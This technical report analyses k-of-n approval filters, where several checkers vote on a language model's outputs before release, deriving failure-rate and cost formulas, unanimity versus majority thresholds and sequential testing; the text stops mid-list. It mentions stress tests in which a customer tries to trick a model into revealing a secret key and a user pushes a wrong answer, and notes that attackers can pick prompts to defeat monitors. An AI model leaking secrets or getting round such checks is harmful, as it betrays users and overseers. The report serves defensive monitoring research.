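# Releasing AI outputs only after k of n checkers approve: how failure rate and cost scale

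## How the filter works and how it is measured

A k-of-n approval filter screens the outputs of a large language model, an AI program that writes text, before anyone uses them. One model, the generator, proposes an output. Then n checkers, which can be other models or ordinary programs, each approve or reject it. The system releases the output if at least k checkers approve it. Otherwise, the system discards it and the generator tries again.

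The filter uses extra computing to make outputs more reliable, so it suits jobs where a wrong or unsafe answer does more harm than a slow or expensive one. Watts and Sokol (2024) proposed it for language models in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, using the example of a customer service bot that must not give away a password. The two measures of a filter's performance are its failure rate, which is the share of released outputs that are bad, and its cost per release, which is the expected spending on generation and checks per released output.

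### One cycle

1. The generator writes an output in response to a request.
2. The system runs n checks. Each checker sees the output, usually with the request, but not the other checkers' verdicts.
3. The system counts the approvals.
4. With k or more approvals it releases the output and stops. With fewer it goes back to step 1.

In the basic version, step 1 generates a new output each time without using information about why the last attempt failed. Several working systems instead revise the rejected output. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, list the errors in them and repair them, and accepted a solution only if it passed five checks out of five. *VeriMath* (2026) describes an exam-question generator that requires three passes in a row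 and limits the number of repairs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and checks proofs, and the search stops early if a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

All three require unanimity (k = n), so one rejection blocks the output. Revising a rejected output probably makes the next attempt better on average, but it complicates the arithmetic because a generator given the checkers' objections can fix the problems they flagged and leave the ones they missed. The formulas below assume fresh draws, meaning attempts generated without that feedback.

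### The quantities

An output is bad if the system should not release it because it is unsafe or wrong, and good otherwise. The bad-output rate, b, is the share of the generator's outputs that are bad before any checking.

The approval rate is the chance that one check approves a given output. It averages a_g over good outputs and a_b over bad ones, and a useful checker has a_g well above a_b. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checking errors, calls a_b the false positive rate and 1 − a_g the false negative rate.

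The cost ratio, c, is the cost of one check divided by the cost of generating one output. It varies widely because a check can be a short yes-or-no call to a small model or a long piece of reasoning that costs more than the output. Watts and Sokol measured a ratio of 0.29 on one task and 1.41 on another. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counted a call to a language-model judge as one generation and assigned zero cost to running software tests.

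From the approval rate a comes the pass probability, the chance that an output collects at least k approvals from n checks:

```
p = sum, for i = k to n, of  C(n,i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i)
```

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n checks approve. Each such pattern has probability a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i), and the sum runs over i from k to n. Setting a to a_g gives p_g, the probability that a good output passes, and setting it to a_b gives p_b, the same probability for a bad output. Under unanimity (k = n), the only term is a^n.

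The formula requires the checks to be conditionally independent, meaning that for a given output, knowing one checker's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Verdicts should still be correlated across many outputs, since good outputs ought to collect many approvals and bad ones few. The formula also makes a separate, often less realistic assumption that all bad outputs are as convincing as one another, and likewise for good outputs.

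Each attempt ends in a release with probability

```
s = b × p_b + (1 − b) × p_g
```

and the two measures follow:

```
failure rate      = b × p_b / s
cost per release  = (1 + n × c) / s
```

The cost formula comes from counting attempts. If every attempt has the same chance s of success, the system needs 1/s attempts on average, and each attempt requires one generation and n checks. The formula assumes that every request has good answers and that the generator can find them at the same rate on every try.

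### Two approvals out of three

Suppose a fifth of the generator's outputs are bad (b = 0.2). Each check approves 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones (a_g = 0.9, a_b = 0.2), and costs half as much as generating an output (c = 0.5). The system makes three checks and requires two approvals to release an output.

A good output passes with exactly two approvals or with all three:

```
p_g = 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972
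p_b = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104
```

It is easiest to follow 1,000 proposals through the filter (the fractions are averages).

| | Good | Bad | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Released | 777.6 | 20.8 | 798.4 |
| Discarded | 22.4 | 179.2 | 201.6 |

Of the 798.4 released outputs, 20.8 are bad, a failure rate of 2.6%. The 1,000 generations and 3,000 checks cost 1,000 + 1,500 = 2,500 units, or 3.13 units per released output.

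With no filter, the failure rate would be 20% at a cost of 1. A single check with the same checker would give 5.3% at a cost of 1.97. The two extra checks halve that failure rate and add a little over the cost of one generation. Most of the cost comes from the checks themselves, and very little comes from discarding good outputs, since the filter rejects fewer than 3% of them.

### Why the failure rate is not the chance that a bad output passes

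In the example a bad output has a 10.4% chance of getting through, yet only 2.6% of releases are bad. The pass probability p_b starts from a bad output and asks how often it survives. The failure rate starts from a release and asks how often it is bad, so it depends on how many bad outputs went in and on how many good ones came out beside them. In terms of odds:

```
bad releases : good releases = b/(1 − b) × p_b/p_g
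```

The checkers control only the last factor. If the same three checkers review a generator whose proposals are bad 90% of the time, p_b stays at 10.4%, but the failure rate rises to 49% and the cost per release to about 13. A developer who measures a filter on easy requests and then deploys it on hard ones can therefore see a higher failure rate and cost than expected, even with the same checkers.

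*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. In selective prediction, a system answers some questions and declines others, and researchers judge its rule for choosing by the error rate on the questions it answers. A soundness guarantee instead bounds the chance of accepting each false claim, without averaging over tasks. A failure rate is an average, so it holds for the mix of requests used to measure it. Someone who can choose the requests, such as an attacker looking for prompts that make the generator misbehave, can raise b at will.

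Trying again does not lower the failure rate either. Iyengar derives the chance of ending with a correct, accepted answer when the system may draw up to N outputs:

```
(1 − failure rate) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 while the first does not change. In the example, the ceiling is 97.4%, and three draws reach 96.6%. Extra draws make the system more likely to release something, but making the released output more trustworthy requires better checks, more checks, a higher k or a better generator.

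### What counts as a separate check

A second check is worth paying for only if its result could differ from the first. The cheapest second check is to ask the same model again. Watts and Sokol's checkers are identical copies of one model, and their verdicts differ only because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random those choices are.

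Running the same judge again adds more for some models than for others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, set the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, and ran four judge models ten times each on the same pairs of answers. Depending on the judge, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate on one benchmark was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports the same uneven pattern at temperature 1. Its two judges' verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average, but never on many questions and almost at random on others. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs of a dozen listed judges matched the same judge's majority verdict at least 96% of the time on one benchmark and at least 91% on another.

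These judges were mostly scoring answers or choosing the better of two, not approving a single one, so the percentages do not carry over directly, though the pattern probably does. Where a model gives nearly the same verdict every time, ten repeats cost ten times as much as one check and add little, and if that verdict is wrong, the extra votes do not help. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the same model of independent checks under unanimity, but warns that different random seeds alone do not justify assuming independence. Verdicts can still be correlated because the output itself is difficult or because of a systematic misunderstanding.

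A different model is more promising as a second checker, though different models share many mistakes. Developers do not always use one. The checker in *VeriMath*, for example, differs from its generator in its prompt and sampling settings but does not come from a completely different model family. Another option is to have each check examine a different part of the output. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, first check a whole proof, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and reject it as soon as any check finds an error. These checks have different approval rates, so the simple binomial formula does not apply to them.

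A checker can also be a program, such as a script that compares an answer with a key, a set of software tests, or a proof checker like Lean. A program normally returns the same verdict every time, so it counts as one check however often the system runs it. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi collect, on a set of competition problems called MATH-500, an answer-matching program approved no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones (a_b = 0, a_g = 0.896), while a language model approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones (a_b = 0.336, a_g = 0.838). But answer-matching needs the right answer in advance, which a system in live use rarely has. Software tests do not need it, but they tend to let faulty programs through. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the intended one.

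### Voting among answers and picking the best

Self-consistency, a better-known method, also uses extra computing to produce multiple outputs. A model answers the same question several times, and the system returns the most common final answer. This works only when separate answers can match, and it fails when the most common answer is wrong. Iyengar gives an example in which at least one sample from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct for 98% of mathematics problems, but the majority answer was correct for only about 43%. The k-of-n filter can release a good output even if the generator rarely produces it, provided the checkers recognise it.

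In best-of-N, the system generates N outputs, a verifier scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong verifier can pick up correct but rare responses that self-consistency would miss. Unlike the filter, best-of-N always returns an output, even when all N are bad. Its reliability depends on how often the top-scoring outputs are correct, while the filter's depends on the share of correct outputs among all those that pass. Iyengar treats which method is more reliable as an empirical question.

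Direct comparisons are hard to interpret. Huang and Yang solved five of six Olympiad problems with each of three models. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when they picked the best of 32 solutions. But Huang and Yang's pipeline also repairs solutions between checks, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule.

### Where the rule comes from

The mathematics goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that decides between two options by majority vote, where each voter is right with the same probability and independently of the rest. If that probability is above one half, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be right eventually, but if it is below one half, each addition makes the group more likely to be wrong.

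Reliability engineers use the same calculation for machines. In *The Reliability of K Out of N Systems*, Boland and Proschan (1983) define a k-out-of-n system as n independent components that works if and only if at least k of them work. A series system, such as a chain that fails when any link breaks, is n out of n, and a parallel system, such as a set of backup pumps, is 1 out of n. The components may differ in reliability, as checkers from different sources do.

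The closest earlier model comes from economics. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study a committee of n members that accepts a project if k or more approve. Their model uses the binomial formula above, with separate approval probabilities for good and bad projects and a price for each evaluation. They find that a worse pool of projects calls for a larger k, and that a committee's decisions approach perfection as n grows, provided k/n lies between the two approval probabilities. This condition is looser than Condorcet's. Checkers that approve 40% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones are usable if k is about a quarter of n, even though each rejects most good work. Sah and Stiglitz argue that real committees stay fallible because evaluation costs money.

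The project committee does not get a replacement for a project it rejects, so rejecting a good one loses its profit, which lowers the best k. In the filter, a wrongly rejected output only leads to one more cycle, so a strict rule does less harm, at least while the generator can keep producing good outputs.

Watts and Sokol added the regeneration step and applied the whole scheme to language models. In their 2024 version, k is the number of disapprovals that blocks an output. In their August 2026 workshop version, which has the same title and uses the name Repeated Checking with Regeneration, k is the number of approvals an output needs. Blocking at k disapprovals is the same as requiring n − k + 1 approvals. The two conventions agree for two out of three, but for four out of six the 2024 version requires only three approvals, while the 2026 version requires four.

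## Failure rate and cost when all checks are independent

The simplest version of the theory assumes that every good output has the same approval rate, a_g, and every bad output the same rate, a_b. Four numbers then determine the failure rate and cost for any n and k. Watts and Sokol call this their first estimator and applied it to two tasks. In the maths task, GPT-4o-mini answers a problem, a scripted user insists on a wrong answer, and the output is bad if the model's reply gives any wrong answer. In the password task, a customer tries to trick GPT-3.5-turbo into revealing a secret key. Repeated checks on a sample of outputs gave these estimates:

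| | Maths task | Password task |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-output rate, b | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Approval rate for good outputs, a_g | 0.729 | 0.953 |
| Approval rate for bad outputs, a_b | 0.206 | 0.184 |
| Cost ratio, c | 0.293 | 1.41 |

The maths checkers are mediocre but cheap. The password checkers are much more accurate, but each check costs more than writing the reply.

As before, the failure rate is b × p_b / s and the cost per release is (1 + n × c) / s, where s = b × p_b + (1 − b) × p_g is the chance that an attempt ends in a release. When checkers wrongly reject good outputs, p_g falls and the cost per release rises almost in proportion. The failure rate rises only if p_b falls by a smaller proportion than p_g. Raising k while keeping n fixed lowers both, but p_b falls by a larger proportion as long as a_g exceeds a_b, so releases become more reliable and the cost per release rises.

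### Unanimity and the Odds Law

Under unanimity the pass probabilities are a_g^n and a_b^n, and the failure formula becomes a straight line once it is written in log-odds:

```
ln(good releases / bad releases) = ln((1 − b)/b) + n × ln(a_g/a_b)
```

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives this from Bayes' rule. An approval is a_g/a_b times as likely for a good output as for a bad one, so each independent approval multiplies the odds that the output is good by that ratio. The ratio is 3.5 on the maths task and 5.2 on the password task, so each approval adds 1.26 to the log-odds on the maths task and 1.64 on the password task.

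If a_g equals a_b, the ratio is 1 and no number of checks helps. If a_g is below a_b, the checkers are still informative, and Aksu points out that one can simply swap their verdicts. In between, a checker that is only slightly better than useless still works, but needs many repetitions. To reach a target failure rate δ, unanimity needs

```
n ≥ [ ln((1 − δ)/δ) + ln(b/(1 − b)) ] / ln(a_g/a_b)
```

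Aksu's example has a generator that is right 55% of the time and checkers that approve 80% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. Requiring approval from all five checkers cuts the failure rate from 45% to 0.08%. The system also rejects about two thirds of the good outputs, so each released output takes about 33 calls on average, counting each check and each generation as one call. Aksu estimates that a majority vote among the generator's answers would need about 1,400 samples to reach a similar failure rate, because 55% accuracy is barely better than a coin flip.

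The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, which makes unanimity look very cheap. But the expected number of attempts grows by a factor of up to 1/a_g with each check. Aksu treats this factor as negligible when a_g is close to 1. It is already visible in the simulation that Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, ran with a checker whose ratio is 6:

| Unanimous checks | Share of releases that are correct | Calls per release | Calls added by the last check |
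|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 88.0% | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 97.8% | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 17.3 | 5.6 |

Each check adds 1.79 to the log-odds but costs more than the one before. Aksu simulated the checkers, so the table confirms the arithmetic but not the independence assumption. The straight line also depends on the shared approval rates. Han (2026) shows in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that the line overstates the gain from every check after the first if some bad outputs are more convincing than others.

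### What k does when n is 20

The maths task shows what happens when good outputs do not pass reliably. With 20 checks on every output, its approval rates give the following results:

| Approvals needed out of 20 | Good outputs that pass | Failure rate | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.96% | 1 in 17 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 99.2% | 1 in 190 | 18.1 |
| 12 | 93.5% | 1 in 4,200 | 19.3 |
| 14 | 71.5% | 1 in 160,000 | 25.2 |
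| 16 | 33.4% | 1 in 9.5 million | 54 |
| 18 | 6.2% | 1 in 700 million | 290 |
| 20 | 0.18% | 1 in 58 billion | 10,000 |

Raising the number of required approvals from 8 to 12 makes bad releases about 240 times rarer and adds 2.3 units of cost. Raising it from 18 to 20 makes them 84 times rarer but multiplies the cost by 35. Good outputs get 14.6 approvals on average, so a threshold well below that discards few of them, while one well above it discards nearly all.

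Requiring all 20 checks to approve gives a far lower failure rate than requiring 12 of 20 (1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ against 2.4 × 10⁻⁴), so comparing only their costs would be unfair. At similar failure rates, running more checks and allowing some rejections costs much less than running fewer and requiring unanimity. Ten unanimous checks give a failure rate of 1 in 190,000 at a cost of 244, while 14 of 20 gives 1 in 160,000 at a cost of 25. Likewise, 33 of 50 has a slightly lower failure rate than 20 of 20 and costs about 46 instead of 10,000.

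The log-odds explain why forgiving rejections is safe. On the maths task an approval adds 1.26 to the log-odds that an output is good, and a rejection subtracts 1.07. A good output gets approvals 72.9% of the time, so an average check on it adds

```
0.729 × 1.264 − 0.271 × 1.075 = 0.63
```

When approval must be unanimous, every check on a released output contributes the full 1.26, twice as much. But the wait for a good output that happens to get no rejections becomes very long.

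A count threshold treats all releases alike, though they are not equally safe. Under the 12-of-20 rule, an output with exactly 12 approvals has a 0.23% chance of being bad, about ten times the average for all releases. Most releases have 14 or more approvals, which pulls the average down.

Unanimity is sometimes a good choice. On the password task, where a_g is 0.953, requiring all three checks to approve passes 86% of good outputs and gives a failure rate of 0.2% at a cost of 7.7. No other choice of n and k matches that failure rate at a lower cost. With checkers this accurate, unanimity stays competitive up to about six or seven checks.

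### Why cost explodes above a_g

The cost rises steeply in the table because a threshold above a_g asks good outputs to do better than their own average. The chance of that shrinks exponentially as n grows. The rate depends on a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two approval rates are:

```
D(x||y) = x × ln(x/y) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))
```

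Suppose each of n independent checks approves with probability y. If x is above y, the chance that a share x or more of the checks approve is at most e^(−n × D(x||y)), a standard result called the Chernoff bound. Here D(x||y) is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no distributions with approval probabilities x and y. It is zero when x equals y and grows as they move apart. For large n, the true chance shrinks at the same exponential rate as the bound.

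Let the system require a fixed share t of approvals, so that k = t × n, with t above a_g. Good outputs then pass with probability at most e^(−n × D(t||a_g)), and bad outputs pass even less often. The release probability s therefore cannot exceed that figure either, which gives

```
cost per release ≥ (1 + n × c) × e^(n × D(t||a_g))
```

So the cost grows at least exponentially in n for every threshold share above a_g, and it grows faster the further the share is above a_g. For unanimity the exponent D(1||a_g) is −ln(a_g), or 0.316 on the maths task, and each extra check divides the pass probability of good outputs by 1.37. With an 80% threshold the exponent is 0.014, and the exponential factor doubles about every 51 checks. On the password task, unanimity has an exponent of 0.048, which is why it rejects few good outputs when n is small.

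### Long chains of steps

The difference between unanimity and a lower threshold matters most when failure rates must be very low, as they must be in long tasks. Suppose a system works through a task of N steps and filters each one separately. Each accepted result feeds into the next step, and a wrong result spoils everything after it. The chance of at least one error is then at most N times the failure rate per step, so keeping the whole chain's failure chance at δ requires a failure rate of about δ/N per step.

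Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the failure rate and cost formulas for unanimity in this setting. They find that the number of checks per attempt needs to grow only with ln(N/δ), but the expected number of generations grows like

```
N × (N/δ)^γ     where γ = −ln(a_g) / ln(a_g/a_b)
```

The exponent γ compares how many good outputs a unanimous check rejects with how much evidence it adds. It is 0.25 for the maths task's checkers and 0.03 for the password task's. A chain 10,000 times as long would need ten times as many generations per step with the maths checkers, but only about 30% more with the password checkers.

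*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* finds the same exponent and compares unanimity with majority checking. At a fixed overall reliability, the total cost of generation and checks scales as follows:

```
unanimity:   N^(1 + γ) × log N
majority:    N × log N   (or less)
```

The result for majority checking requires a_g to be above one half and a_b below it. Under that condition a bound due to Hoeffding shows that both kinds of mistake shrink exponentially as n grows:

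```
chance that a good output fails a majority vote  ≤ e^(−2n × (a_g − 1/2)²)
chance that a bad output passes a majority vote  ≤ e^(−2n × (1/2 − a_b)²)
```

Adding checks makes good outputs more likely to pass under majority checking but less likely to pass under unanimity. A system that uses majority checking can therefore add the roughly log N checks that a longer chain requires without multiplying the number of attempts.

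For a chain of 1,000 steps with the maths task's approval rates, keeping the whole chain's failure rate to 1% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. Requiring 10 approvals out of 10 achieves this and takes about 244,000 generations over the chain. Requiring 14 out of 20 also achieves it and takes about 25,000 generations. These figures assume that every step has the same approval rates and that attempts continue until one passes.

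A majority threshold is convenient for the proof, but it is not the best one here. The same argument works for any fixed share of approvals strictly between a_b and a_g, as Sah and Stiglitz's condition suggests.

### Finding the pairs worth using

A developer who knows the four numbers can find the best n and k by brute force. Watts and Sokol compute the failure rate and cost of each pair and discard a pair if another is both cheaper and more reliable. The remaining pairs form the cost-failure frontier. The developer then sets a maximum failure rate and chooses the cheapest pair that meets it.

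The 12-of-20 rule does not survive this test. Requiring 11 of 17 costs 18.5 instead of 19.3 and has a failure rate of 1 in 5,200 instead of 1 in 4,200. Five of the pairs that do survive on the maths task are:

| n | k | Failure rate | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31.6% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 17.9% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.73% | 12.0 |
| 17 | 11 | 0.019% | 18.5 |

These pairs lie close to a line on which k rises by about five for every eight checks added. For a given n, a much lower k lets more bad outputs through and saves almost nothing, since nearly all good outputs already pass. A much higher k discards many good outputs. The useful thresholds are therefore a little below the average number of approvals for a good output, a_g × n, which grows in proportion to n. Watts and Sokol saw this pattern from near the smallest values of n they tested and suggest using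 it to shorten the search.

The frontier also looks straight when plotted as the logarithm of the failure rate against cost. With k in the useful range, p_g stays fairly close to 1, so the cost is roughly (1 + n × c)/(1 − b), which rises by a fixed amount per check. Each added check also cuts p_b, and therefore the failure rate, by a roughly constant factor. It is therefore natural to describe a filter by the added cost of each tenfold cut in failures.

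Watts and Sokol fitted a line to each frontier and found that each tenfold cut in failure rate adds a cost of 3.84 generations on the maths task and 3.52 on the password task. (They give the password slope as 0.654 in the 2024 version and 0.284 in the 2026 version, which agree if the first uses natural logarithms and the second base 10.) At these rates, the estimated cost of reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion is about 50 times that of an unchecked output on the maths task and 41 times on the password task.

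Those last figures are extrapolations far beyond what any test could confirm. They follow from the formulas if the approval rates are exactly uniform and the checks exactly independent, and a small departure from either assumption can greatly change a failure rate of one in a trillion.

### The price of a tenfold cut in the limit

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with cost, but they do not calculate the best possible slope. For uniform approval rates, this slope has a simple form. The derivation below is this report's own and uses only their two formulas and the Chernoff bound.

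Fix a threshold share t between a_b and a_g, and let n grow with k = t × n. Good outputs average more than t approvals per check, so p_g approaches 1. Bad outputs average fewer, so p_b shrinks like e^(−n × D(t||a_b)). Ignoring factors that grow or shrink more slowly than exponentially,

```
failure rate      ≈ b/(1 − b) × e^(−n × D(t||a_b))
cost per release  ≈ n × c / (1 − b)
```

Dividing the negative logarithm of the failure rate by the cost makes n cancel:

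```
−ln(failure rate) / cost  →  (1 − b) × D(t||a_b) / c
```

D(t||a_b) increases as t moves up from a_b, so a higher threshold gives a better slope, as long as t stays below a_g. At t = a_g about half of the good outputs fail, which doubles the cost and halves the slope. Above a_g the cost grows exponentially, while the logarithm of the failure rate still changes only in proportion to n, so the slope goes to zero. The best strategy is therefore to let t approach a_g from below, and the limiting slope is

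```
(1 − b) × D(a_g||a_b) / c
```

D(a_g||a_b) is the 0.63 that appeared earlier as the average evidence from one check on a good output. Aksu derives the same quantity as the expected log-odds gain from a verdict on a correct answer. The factor c/(1 − b) is the cost of adding one check to every attempt, spread over the releases. A tenfold cut requires ln(10) = 2.30 units of evidence, so its price is 2.30 × c / ((1 − b) × D(a_g||a_b)):

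| | Maths task | Password task |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence per check, D(a_g‖a_b) | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| Checks per tenfold cut | 3.65 | 1.61 |
| Cost of one more check, per release | 0.77 | 1.81 |
| Limiting price of a tenfold cut | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Fitted price | 3.84 | 3.52 |

The two tasks are very different but have almost the same cost, because the password checkers provide more than twice as much evidence per check but also cost more than twice as much to add to the filter.

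Halving the cost of a check halves the limiting price. Improving the generator lowers this price only by raising 1 − b, which helps a lot when most outputs are bad and very little when most are already good. On the maths task, halving b from 0.62 to 0.31 would bring the price down from 2.8 to about 1.6, while on the password task, halving it from 0.22 to 0.11 would bring it from 2.9 to about 2.5. A check can use nearly as many tokens as solving the problem, even when the verdict is one word. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra carry out chains of modular arithmetic, a yes-or-no check used 0.874 times as many tokens as solving the step.

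The threshold k matters as much as the checkers. If a developer kept k at half of n on the maths task, the evidence per check would be D(0.5||0.206) = 0.21 instead of 0.63, and each tenfold cut in the failure rate would take the equivalent of about 8.4 generations in the limit. Majority checking scales the right way for long chains, but with these checkers it uses about three times as many checks as necessary.

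### Why real filters pay more than the limit

The fitted prices are 20% to 40% above the limiting ones because, with a finite number of checks, k must be set below a_g × n. The number of approvals a good output receives varies by chance. With 50 checks on the maths task, a good output receives 36.5 approvals on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. A threshold of 36 would reject a large share of good outputs, while a threshold of 33 passes about 90% of them.

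Near these thresholds, widening that safety margin by lowering k by one approval makes bad releases roughly seven to ten times more common, which undoes most of a tenfold cut in the failure rate. The best margin grows more slowly than n, roughly like √(n × ln n). Its share of n therefore shrinks like √(ln n / n), so the cost of a tenfold cut approaches its limit only slowly.

A normal approximation to the binomial shows roughly how slowly the price approaches its limit. On the maths task, it gives a price of about 3.8 generations when n is near 50, close to the fitted value, and still about 3.0 at n = 1,000, where the predicted failure rate is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Watts and Sokol's line also steepens slightly at the low end, from a slope of 0.260 to about 0.266, which corresponds to a price of 3.76. The limiting price is useful for comparing checkers and seeing which changes matter, but a developer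 budgeting for a real filter should use the enumerated frontier.

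## Running the checks one at a time to save cost

A filter that sends every output to all n checkers pays for many checks that cannot change the result. Under the 12-of-20 rule, for example, an output with nine rejections can get at most 11 approvals, so there is no reason to check it further. Watts and Sokol suggest running the checkers one at a time when money matters more than time. The filter can then stop as soon as an output has k approvals, or has n − k + 1 rejections and can no longer reach k.

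Early stopping leaves the failure rate exactly as it was. The filter quits only when the remaining verdicts could not change the result, so each output meets the same fate as it would after all n checks. This holds for every single output, whether or not the checks are independent. The pass probabilities p_g and p_b and the release probability s therefore stay the same, and only the number of checks in the cost formula changes:

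```
cost per release = (1 + c × v) / s     where v = b × v_b + (1 − b) × v_g
```

Here v_g and v_b are the average numbers of checks on a good and on a bad output.

On the maths task (a_g = 0.729, a_b = 0.206, b = 0.62), each check rejects a bad output with probability 0.794, so the ninth rejection arrives after about 9/0.794 = 11.3 checks. A good output would need 12/0.729 = 16.5 checks on average to collect 12 approvals. The true average is 16.2, because about 6.5% of good outputs reach nine rejections first. Together,

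```
v = 0.62 × 11.3 + 0.38 × 16.2 = 13.2 checks instead of 20
```

and the cost per release falls from 19.3 to 13.7. The saving is smaller when most outputs are good and the rule demands nearly every approval. On the password task, three out of three falls only from 7.7 to 6.7, since most outputs need all three checks anyway.

Watts and Sokol add that early stopping slightly changes the frontier of useful pairs in favour of stricter rules, which reject bad outputs sooner. When every check is run, 11 of 16 costs 19.9, a little more than 12 of 20. With early stopping both cost 13.7, but 11 of 16 has a failure rate of 1 in 10,500, compared with 1 in 4,200 for 12 of 20.

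### Stopping at the first rejection

Under unanimity the filter can quit at the first rejection. Check number j + 1 takes place only if the first j checks all approved, which has probability a^j, so an output with approval rate a receives on average

```
1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1) = (1 − a^n)/(1 − a)   checks
```

Zhao and colleagues use this sum to calculate the cost of unanimous checking with early stopping. As n grows, the average number of checks per attempt approaches b/(1 − a_b) + (1 − b)/(1 − a_g), which is 2.2 on the maths task. Their result also shows that early stopping doesn't change how many good outputs a unanimous rule rejects, so the number of generations stays the same. In a chain of N steps, early stopping removes the extra factor of log N from the checking cost, but that cost still grows like N^(1 + γ).

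On the maths task, early stopping cuts the cost of the 10-of-10 rule from 244 units to 101, 62 of which go to generation. It cuts the cost of the 14-of-20 rule, which has a similar failure rate, from 25 to 17. The 10-of-10 rule saves more but still costs about six times as much.

### Repeated passes in mathematics systems

The Olympiad pipeline of Huang and Yang applies its five-out-of-five rule only when it is about to accept a solution. They did not measure the verifier's error rates, but report that it seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. It more often flags gaps in the argument that a mathematician would consider trivial.

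Requiring all five runs to pass compounds this kind of mistake. A sound solution that passed each run 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. To reduce the effect, an optional step deletes mistaken items from the list of reported problems, and the model can rewrite a passage that the verifier misunderstood instead of starting again. With early stopping, such a sound solution would use 4.1 runs on average, and a flawed one that passes 20% of runs would use 1.25.

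Shao and colleagues don't stop at a proof's first rejection, because the remaining checks help separate a nearly correct proof from a hopeless one. Their search starts with 64 proofs and makes 64 checks on each, or 4,096 in all. It ranks the proofs by average score and gives the generator some of the checks, preferably ones that found problems, to guide a repair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds. This passing requirement is very strict, since a sound proof that passed each check independently 99% of the time would pass all 64 only 53% of the time.

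### Wald's sequential test

Early stopping saves checks but still applies the same approval threshold to every output. On the maths task, an output that gets 12 approvals in a row has a 1 in 2.4 million chance of being bad, while one that gets 12 approvals and 8 rejections has a 0.23% chance, or about 1 in 435. The first output needed fewer checks than it received, and the second needed more.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a better procedure in the 1940s for industrial quality control. His sequential probability ratio test has no fixed n and keeps a running score that starts at zero. An approval adds ln(a_g/a_b) and a rejection subtracts ln((1 − a_b)/(1 − a_g)). For the maths task, these are the 1.26 and 1.07 units of evidence calculated earlier.

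The filter releases the output when the score reaches an upper limit A, discards it when the score falls to a lower limit −B, and otherwise runs another check. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer checks on average, whether the output is good or bad.

In many uses of the test, both kinds of error are serious, so both limits must be far from zero. The filter can set the lower limit close to zero because discarding a good output only means generating another. After two straight rejections, a maths output has about a 7% chance of being good, compared with 38% for a new one, so it makes sense to discard it and try again.

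Approvals and rejections are almost equally strong evidence on this task, so a simple count closely approximates Wald's test. An output is released once its approvals lead by seven and discarded once its rejections lead by two. The classical gambler's ruin formula gives the chance of reaching one limit before the other. A good output passes 86% of the time and takes 12.6 checks on average, including the cases where it is discarded. A bad output passes about once in 13,500 tries and takes 3.4 checks on average.

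| Rule on the maths task | Failure rate | Checks per attempt | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20, all checks run | 1 in 4,200 | 20 | 19.3 |
| 12 of 20, early stopping | 1 in 4,200 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Release at a lead of 7, discard at −2 | 1 in 7,200 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

The lead rule halves the original cost and lowers the failure rate. The risk also varies less between released outputs, since none has more than about a 1 in 4,300 chance of being bad.

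### Why the bad-output rate drops out of the slope

Running all n checks lowers the logarithm of the failure rate by at most (1 − b) × D(a_g||a_b)/c per unit of cost. The factor 1 − b appears because every bad output receives as many checks as a good one. A sequential test removes this factor in four steps.

1. Any sequence of verdicts that lifts the score to A is at least e^A times as likely for a good output as for a bad one. Adding up all such sequences gives p_b ≤ e^(−A) × p_g, so A needs to be about ln(1/p_b).
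2. Each check on a good output raises the score by D(a_g||a_b) on average, so a good output that passes needs about ln(1/p_b)/D(a_g||a_b) checks.
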